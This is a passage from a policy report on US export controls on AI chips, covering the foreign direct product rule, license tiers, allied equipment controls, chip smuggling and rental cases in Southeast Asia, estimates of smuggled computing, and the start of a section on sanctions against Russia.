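The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the US government aimed a version at Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes how officials reused the approach in 2022 for other Chinese organizations and for Russia. The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, now has about ten versions of the rule in its regulations, including one for AI chips.

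Suppose a German company designs an AI chip, a foundry in Taiwan (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) produces it, and a data center in Malaysia orders 1,000.

To meet the product test, the chip must belong to a listed category, such as AI chips above a set level of performance, and have one of two links to American technology. The first is that the chip is the direct product of listed technology or software under US control, such as certain chip design programs. The second is that the factory that makes it, or any "major component" of that factory, is the product of listed American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment and equipment built outside the United States. One machine based on listed American technology is therefore enough to establish the second link, and advanced factories in Taiwan have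 many.

The destination test for AI chips now covers every country, so the German chip falls under US export law whoever the buyer is. Whether the sale needs a license depends on separate rules about the country, the buyer and the use. Malaysia has been on the list of countries where these chips need a license since 19 November 2026, so this order needs one unless the data center belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. An order for the same chips from a French company for ordinary use in France would not need a license, but an order from the French subsidiary of a Chinese company would.

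Whoever ships the chips must get the license. If the Taiwanese foundry sends them straight to Malaysia, it has to apply to Washington. If it delivers them to Germany first, the designer has to apply before sending them on to Malaysia. If the data center later sells them to another Malaysian company, that sale needs a license too, even though no American company takes part in any of these transactions.

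American inspectors cannot enter a Taiwanese factory at will, but the US government can fine companies that do business in the United States and cut off their supply of American machines, parts and software. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a European company agreed to a $1.5 million settlement in January 2026. Its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a foundry on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations that face special license requirements.

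### From one country to three tiers

The first AI chip controls, issued on 7 October 2022, were aimed at China. They left an obvious detour, since a Chinese company could buy the chips for a subsidiary abroad or through a trader in another country. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules, and from November 2023 more than 40 other countries needed licenses too. They came from three existing groups in US export law:

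- D:1, countries of national security concern
- D:4, countries of concern over missile technology
- D:5, countries under a US arms embargo, including China

Some close partners in these groups were exempt. The 2023 rules also covered subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever they operated. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) notes that officials restated this in May 2026 because companies were unsure whether it still applied. Foundries also needed a license to supply 13 Chinese organizations involved in developing advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

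In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the license requirement to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without an individual license if they certified that they would follow the rules. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an arms embargo, for which officials would normally refuse a license.

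Every other country was in the middle tier, including Poland, India, Singapore and Brazil. Officials would normally approve licenses for a middle-tier country until it reached a cap for 2025 to 2027, and refuse them after that. The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 of them. A country could get its cap raised to as much as double by giving the US government security assurances, and approved data center operators could obtain chips through a separate route.

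The cap was a direct response to displacement. A country can pass on only the chips it receives, so limiting its imports limits how many it can divert, even if customs officers check nothing. But India and Luxembourg had the same cap despite very different lawful needs. A separate exception let each buyer outside the bottom tier receive 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Thirty front companies with different owners could together have used this exception to obtain as many chips as a country's cap allowed.

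The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, before officials had enforced it, according to the law firm Baker Botts, so the tiers were never tested. Morrison Foerster reports that the government thought the rule could hinder American innovation and complicate relations with partner countries. Many of the governments facing caps were friendly to the United States, which also needs their help to catch diversion.

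### Who needs a license in December 2026

The withdrawn rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 and restored a narrower system based on the older country groups. The new rule also kept the worldwide destination test, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, so the United States can add a country to the license list without first extending its claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

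| Destination or buyer | Is a license needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Usually not |
| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4, except some close partners | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for companies headquartered in the US |
| China and Macau, for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips | Yes, decided case by case |
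| China and Macau, for more advanced chips | Yes, normally refused |
| Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries | Yes |
| Data centers anywhere that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Yes, decided case by case |

The five countries in the third row are there because American officials see a higher than normal risk of diversion. The bureau also warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in US export law. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trade with non-members, this threat gives governments a commercial reason to cooperate, but here the United States alone decides which governments have done enough.

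In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell the H200 and weaker chips to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote use. According to the law firm Pillsbury, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. A 25 percent tariff applies when chips intended for sale to China enter the United States.

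It is less clear how strictly officials review these applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals. Licensed sales give Chinese companies less reason to smuggle chips or buy from Huawei, but they also supply some of the computing power that the controls were meant to withhold.

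### Why the rule depends on American tools and allied governments

The rule's legal claim depends on the factory using American technology. If a foundry could make advanced chips using only machines and software from other countries, its chips would not meet the product test, and the threat of cutting off supplies would lose its force. ishanvnagpal similarly argues in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)* that the approach depends on American dominance in technology. That dominance is substantial for now, because American companies make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and much of the software used to design it. But each new use of the rule gives foreign manufacturers another reason to look for alternatives.

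The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japan also makes lithography and other chipmaking equipment. If either country had sold freely to China, Chinese foundries could have filled many of the gaps left by the American controls. Dutch and Japanese policy is therefore a good test of whether the United States could have controlled chips alone.

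Japan and the Netherlands adopted their controls later than the United States. Japan added immersion lithography machines, the generation before the most advanced, and other equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023, nine months after the first American rules. The Netherlands put the same machines on its list on 9 September 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, although it had started licensing exports of the newer models a year earlier. China accounted for almost half of ASML's revenue from new machines in the first half of 2024. Much of that equipment was for older types of chip, and some of it filled earlier orders, so not all of these sales were a rush to buy before the deadline. But the delay gave Chinese foundries time to stock up on machines that they can use for years.

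From late 2023, the United States claimed authority over some Dutch immersion lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories if they had any American content, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. When the Netherlands extended its own control list, decisions about exporting them returned to the Dutch government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then extended the American claim to more equipment. For certain listed Chinese buyers, it covers a machine that contains even one chip from a factory with American tools, which must be true of nearly every modern machine. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from the new license requirements.

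Allies therefore had to choose between running their own controls and accepting American ones. This probably led them to adopt controls sooner, but their cooperation still mattered because Dutch and Japanese officials license the sales and are better placed than Washington to check servicing and spare parts. An ally that refused outright could also forbid its companies to obey the American rule, forcing Washington to either punish a major supplier or back down.

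Pressure can also lead countries that are not close allies to adopt controls. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips, while the United States was reportedly drafting new restrictions on the country. Baker Botts sees the permit as Malaysia's attempt to avoid being seen as a transshipment hub. The United States still added Malaysia to the license list 16 months later.

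### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

Even the strictest version of the rule, written for Huawei, did not prevent TSMC from making chips that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart one of these processors and found a die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, made by TSMC. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the authorities.

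The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two, so the supply would have been enough for about a million processors, minus any that failed in assembly.

TSMC's factory contained American tools and Huawei was on the Entity List, so all but one of the legal conditions for control were easy to establish. The Huawei rule also requires "knowledge" that Huawei will receive the item or is a party to the deal. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a company can't escape the rule by ignoring obvious signs. But a customer with a plausible business can still deceive it, as Iraq deceived chemical suppliers by ordering through a pesticide firm. The separate controls on AI chips should have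 provided a second check, because Sophgo was Chinese, but they depend on a chip's performance and intended use, which a foundry relies partly on the designer to describe.

In January 2025 the US government began requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026). They can overcome this presumption if an approved or authorized designer is responsible for the chip, or if an approved company packages it. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in countries subject to a license requirement. These changes make the trick harder to repeat, but Huawei had already obtained the dies before they took effect.

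Listed companies can also obtain restricted goods through unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 the government extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed ones. In November 2025 it suspended this change until 9 November 2026, with the possibility of extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### Production moves to China itself

In the drug cases, production or sourcing often moved to a third country, but with AI chips the most important shift is to China, the country the controls target. Its main advanced foundry, SMIC, makes chips for Huawei using Chinese machines and foreign ones it already has. Chips from a production line with American tools can still fall under the foreign direct product rule, and in May 2025 US officials warned companies that dealing in certain Chinese AI chips would probably break the law. That may deter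 buyers in other countries, but Washington has few ways to enforce the rule between two Chinese companies it has already cut off.

Sales of Chinese AI chips have grown quickly. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that the chip designer Biren had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, an increase of nearly 2,000 percent. The percentage is less impressive than it looks because the implied starting revenue was only about $9 million. Hart also cites a projection that Huawei's Ascend chips will have roughly 60 percent of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. Huawei's Eric Xu says that they already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90 percent of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

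These figures measure revenue and market share, not the number of chips made, and market share can exaggerate growth in output. Suppose Chinese companies buy 300,000 domestic chips and 700,000 from Nvidia in one year. If Nvidia's sales to them fall to 30,000 the next year and domestic production doesn't change, the domestic share still rises from 30 to 91 percent. Huawei also has a stock of TSMC dies, so a processor sold as Chinese may contain silicon made in Taiwan.

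Output has almost certainly grown, given Biren's revenue and Huawei's expanding product line, but demand has grown faster. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

Chinese chips are also still weaker than the best American ones. By Hart's figures, the Ascend 910C achieves about 60 to 70 percent of the H100's performance when running language models. On one low-precision measure, it is only about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's newer B300. A buyer might therefore need seven Ascend chips to replace one B300 for some work, along with more electricity and networking equipment. A leakage rate for chips should therefore measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Nobody can calculate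 that rate reliably without production figures.

### Did the controls cause the growth?

The controls may have helped Chinese chipmakers by sending them customers. Chinese technology companies generally preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with familiar software. When they could no longer buy the best ones, they had to place large orders with Huawei and its competitors. Those orders helped pay for research and gave engineers experience with real workloads. Hart attributes Biren's growth to this shift in demand after the United States tightened its controls. On this view, Washington created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers that Beijing could not easily have created by itself.

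The opposing case is that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that American rules still allowed. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei as leading Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) gives both self-reliance and geopolitics as reasons for Nvidia's retreat. Global demand for AI chips has also risen so much that Chinese producers would probably have grown under any policy.

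In January 2026, the United States relaxed its controls, giving Chinese companies the chance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In June, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were still expected to gain market share, and by the autumn Huawei claimed to be ahead of Nvidia. The continued move to domestic chips suggests that Beijing's policy and companies' fear of future restrictions, and not only American controls, were keeping Chinese companies away from Nvidia. This is weak evidence, because approvals may have been slow or few and the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

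Restricting chips probably increased demand for Chinese products and sped up an effort already under way. Restricting chipmaking machines makes it harder to meet that demand, and Huawei's shortage is what one would expect if those restrictions were working. Blocking chips but not machines would have encouraged Chinese production much more, which is another reason the Dutch and Japanese controls matter so much.

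### China's own rules on foreign-made goods

China has copied the method using inputs it dominates. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced controls on overseas products made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A magnet maker in a third country could have needed Beijing's permission to sell to another foreign company, just as TSMC can need Washington's.

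These rules are not currently in force. China suspended them for a year after trade talks with the United States, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the two governments are still negotiating a broader trade deal. The suspension also covers export controls on five rare earths and on some battery materials and technology. China still requires licenses for seven other rare earths, including two important for high-performance magnets, under a rule it introduced in April 2025.

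China has also paused its ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which all have uses in chips or weapons. The pause now runs until 27 January 2027, but exports to American military users remain banned, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China's claim over foreign-made goods, like the American rule, would weaken as other countries developed substitutes. New refineries outside China would reduce its leverage but take years to build. Until then, a company that uses both American tools and Chinese rare earths could need permission from two rival governments for the same sale. The threat also gives Beijing something to trade for looser American controls, so Washington has to consider its own supply of Chinese metals when deciding how strictly to enforce its chip rules.

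## AI chips sent through third countries and rented abroad

The United States claims authority over AI chips anywhere in the world, but its officials can rarely check where a particular chip is. Once a server reaches a warehouse in Singapore or Malaysia, the officials depend on the buyer's paperwork, the seller's checks and the local government. Chinese companies have bought controlled chips that intermediaries sent into China in breach of American law. They have also rented controlled chips in foreign data centers, which was usually lawful until November 2026.

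### From a lawful sale to a Chinese buyer

Most known smuggling cases begin with an ordinary sale. Nvidia or a server maker sells chips to a company outside China that says it will use them itself or names a customer who will. The company then resells or re-exports the chips, which reach China directly or through other brokers. The chips and the first invoice are genuine, but the statement about who will use the chips and where is false.

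Selling the chips inside China is not a crime there, so the sellers take little legal risk once the chips arrive. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public study of the trade, cites newspaper investigations from 2024, one of which found more than 70 distributors and another nearly 100 shops. A chip smuggler mainly has to get the goods out of the last country that might stop them, whereas an ephedrine smuggler has to worry about the police at both ends of the journey.

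Resale prices suggest that the controls made chips scarcer in China but not unavailable. One reseller on Epoch AI's list handled chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million and a resale value of $103 million. For another, the figures were $180 million and $230 million.

### The Super Micro prosecution

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors in New York filed a sealed indictment against the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others on 17 March 2026, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Federal agents arrested Liaw two days later.

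eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the route that prosecutors allege. Liaw and another defendant told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers, many of which Super Micro assembled in the United States. The servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

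The Southeast Asian company spent the $2.5 billion reported in headlines on servers in 2024 and 2025, but not all of those servers are known to have reached China. Prosecutors give a specific figure only for about three weeks in April and May 2025, when they say about $510 million of servers went there. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, about $31,000 a chip, that would be roughly 16,000 chips. Prosecutors also allege that most of the company's other orders ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers went there in total.

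The prosecutors said the company could not have stored or used so many servers. Officials look for the same mismatch between order size and the buyer's capacity in precursor orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security put a hold on shipments to the company long before the indictment became public, though it isn't clear how many servers had already left.

All of this remains an allegation. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Super Micro or any of its other executives in the case, as Fortune (2026) reported in May.

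### Cases in Singapore and Malaysia

In its first major case, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025. The charges concerned servers that Dell and Super Micro had supplied to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Ministers valued the servers at about $390 million and said they did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Two entries on Epoch AI's list, Li Ming and Aperia, appear to match the case. Together they total about 15,600 H100s, also worth $390 million.

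Singapore used fraud law because it does not consider itself obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Lying to a supplier about who will use a server is a crime in Singapore whatever American law requires. But prosecutors in a fraud case must show that somebody was deceived. That would be harder if the supplier's own managers knew where the servers were going, as American prosecutors allege Liaw did.

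The Singapore company Megaspeed is a larger and less certain case. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI uses. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI assumes anywhere from none to all of them were diverted. Tom's Hardware reports that Singapore has confirmed an investigation into possible export control violations. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

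On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six others in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The Commerce Department cited a significant risk that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, so the listing does not show what happened to the missing chips.

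Malaysian authorities seized 72 servers in June 2026, almost a year after the country's permit rule began. If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's standard AI servers do, the seizure covered 576 chips. It shows that Malaysia is willing to stop suspicious goods, but it is small compared with the roughly 16,000 chips that American prosecutors say passed through Southeast Asia in three weeks.

### Did the trade move when Malaysia tightened its rules?

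If Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule displaced the trade, shipments through the country should have fallen soon afterwards while shipments through Thailand, Vietnam or another neighbor rose.

The best available trade data do not settle whether Malaysia's share of restricted chip shipments fell after July 2025. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Its summary of the findings, published in September 2026, does not separate the shipments before July 2025 from those after.

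Smugglers were already using Thailand before the permits. Prosecutors in a Florida case say that smugglers sent chips through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's list includes 400 older A100 chips from the case, and Fortune reports that the government is also seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s. Because smugglers were using both countries at once, a later Thai case would not by itself show that the trade had moved there from Malaysia.

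The US government apparently expects the trade to move, since it added Thailand and three other countries to its license list along with Malaysia. But officials may have chosen some of those countries because they have many data centers.

C4ADS also found at least 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Chinese buyers were therefore still obtaining restricted chips after the Malaysian permits began, though nobody knows by which route the chips came or whether the sellers had imported them earlier. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They must do so by a wide margin, because the 50 shipments it found are worth about half a percent of what the company in the Super Micro case bought.

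### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The study measures each chip against an H100 by its speed at one common type of calculation, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

The researchers combined two estimates. The first starts from the about 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left the lawful supply chain. The researchers reduced this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and increased it for undetected smuggling. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. The total is 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent, and under 200,000 if they detect 80 percent.

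Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central estimate of 25 percent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses this rate to scale up the total from reported cases, which is also uncertain. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine tenths of that total, and no court has established the amount in either case.

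The second estimate, based on the Chinese market, multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each one sold, then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. Its median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist (2025) covered 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table shows the medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

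| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

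The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI modeled its second method on that estimate. If the CNAS researchers misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would have made up about a third of the country's total on the central estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

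Smuggling probably also supplied more computing power in 2025 than Huawei will produce in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tighter controls, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is very roughly equivalent to 150,000 to 400,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000. The ranges of the two estimates overlap, so Huawei's output could be larger.

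The central estimate of the smuggled total is also about three times the size of the world's largest training cluster in early 2025, xAI's Colossus, which had around 200,000 chips. But training a leading model requires having the chips in one place, or in a few closely connected ones. Many Chinese sellers dealt in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, so much of the smuggled computing power was probably scattered among small buyers.

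Lawful sales can matter as much as smuggling. At about the same time, the Institute for Progress warned that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. It described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, based on the number of chips. By speed, the order was equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, or one Colossus, using Epoch AI's figures. The H20 is better suited to running models than to training them, so speed understates its value for running them.

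The United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, which gives a rough idea of leakage. China had lawfully imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s since their introduction in 2024, or perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 a month. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China during the ban. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15,000 a month. In raw computing speed, smuggled chips may therefore have matched much of the lost supply. The leakage rate was lower than this suggests, because smugglers were already active before the ban and would have brought in some of those chips anyway.

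### Renting chips that stay abroad

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing wants to train a model on 2,000 advanced chips. It signs a contract with a data center in Malaysia, sends its software and data over the internet, and downloads the trained model. The chips never leave Malaysia, so customs officers have nothing to find.

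American rules had pushed Chinese companies toward renting chips abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that their foreign subsidiaries also needed a license to receive advanced chips. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips and sold only the use of them, its Chinese customer had not received any. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access a path of least resistance for companies that could not import the chips.

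Tom's Hardware reports that a Chinese startup rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in 32 server racks, from an Indonesian company. The deal seems to have been lawful. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. There is no estimate of total rentals comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, so the figures above understate China's access to advanced chips in 2025 by an unknown amount.

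Renting is easier to control than smuggling in some respects. A government can't recover a smuggled chip from China, but a data center can end a rental contract and give the same chips to another customer. Data centers are also large, use a lot of power and have a known operator, so inspectors can find them. But rentals were legally difficult to control because American export law dealt with the movement of goods. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it, but the administration acted by regulation before the Senate did, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

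### The remote access rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 still controls the chips rather than the computing service itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license when an exporter knows a data center will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

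Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used for the country caps in the withdrawn 2025 rule. That is about 760 H100s or roughly 300 of the newer B200s. The Indonesian rental was more than seven times the threshold. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center that serves Chinese customers, and 760 H100s is a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory uses to train a model.

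Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory, half in Johor and half near Kuala Lumpur. If the two sites share work over a network, the Bureau adds their computing together, which puts the rental over the threshold. If the operator had bought the chips for an American tenant who later left, it would need a license before letting the Chinese laboratory take over that space. This duty passes to whoever has the chips, even if the original seller did nothing wrong.

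Data centers already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chips. This threat is serious for operators that expect to replace their hardware every few years, but much less so for those that plan to run their existing chips until they wear out.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software a shopping site uses to suggest products. This spares many ordinary businesses, but it means that someone will sometimes have to know what a customer runs on the chips as well as who the customer is. Morrison Foerster says the Bureau makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, so some operators may be unsure whether their past business was lawful.

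### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

The first reports suggest the rule will slow some Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

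Z.AI's delay is also partly due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. This had already held up GLM-5.5. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is right, better engineering can make up for some of the missing chips.

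Moonshot's forecast also depends on the company losing access entirely, which has not happened. Existing providers have until February, and the Bureau may approve some licenses. The sources are anonymous, and a company that hopes for looser rules has a reason to stress the damage.

Prices offer a second indication. The cost of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). We would expect a drop if Chinese customers were leaving, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence, and the index starts more than two weeks before the government announced the rule. The search for American tenants is stronger evidence. If they take over the space, the computing will have moved from Chinese companies to American ones, which is the opposite of displacement.

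### Why host governments cooperate, and where they may not

Southeast Asian governments gain more from chip rentals than from smuggling. A smuggled server that spends a week in a Malaysian warehouse earns a trader some money, but it brings the country almost no benefit and causes trouble with Washington. A data center with Chinese tenants brings construction work, loans, electricity sales and perhaps decades of investment. A government would therefore lose fairly little by cracking down on transshipment, but it could lose a large part of a new industry by helping to end the rentals.

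Malaysia has the most at stake. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written about the 2025 rule, described the country as on track to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026. Chinese internet companies have been building in the region for about two years. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia told partners there in late November 2026 that it was temporarily suspending shipments. The suspension hurts operators whether or not they follow the rules, which gives governments a reason to police the industry but also to resent the pressure.

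The American rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so American tenants could replace Chinese ones as a source of income for host countries. Local companies do not get the same exemption, and a government that wants its own AI industry may not consider renting land and electricity to American companies an adequate substitute.

Malaysia planned to alert its data centers about the companies that the United States blacklisted in November. One was Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, which according to the New York Times had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor. An alert is a modest step, but it makes it harder for operators to claim later that they did not know who their customers were.

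Governments willing to stop the diversion still have to find the chips. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case would have been only about 2,000 machines, spread over three weeks and several shipments, in a region whose ports handle tens of millions of containers a year. Customs officers have little chance of finding them without a warning from the supplier or American investigators. C4ADS therefore recommends closer work between the Bureau and governments in the region, and proper checks on who has the chips after a sale. A permit rule like Malaysia's helps mainly by making it an offense to send the chips on without telling the authorities, so officers who get a tip can act under their own law.

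## Western electronics reaching Russia since 2022

Economists have tracked restricted electronics into Russia shipment by shipment, whereas outsiders can only estimate how many AI chips smugglers take into China. Until about the end of 2023, economists could get Russian customs records that showed who made and sold the goods in each shipment and where they came from. These records make Russia the best-measured case in this report of displacement under a large coalition that leaves out major suppliers.

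### The coalition and its common list

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore restricted exports to Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Exporting Commercial Goods* counts 39 members in the official coalition. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not join.

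The coalition's main members later agreed on a list of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programs. By February 2024 the list had 50 items, each defined by a customs code, according to the Bureau's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024). Integrated circuits have the highest priority. It also includes radio and satellite navigation parts, cameras, bearings, optical components, equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

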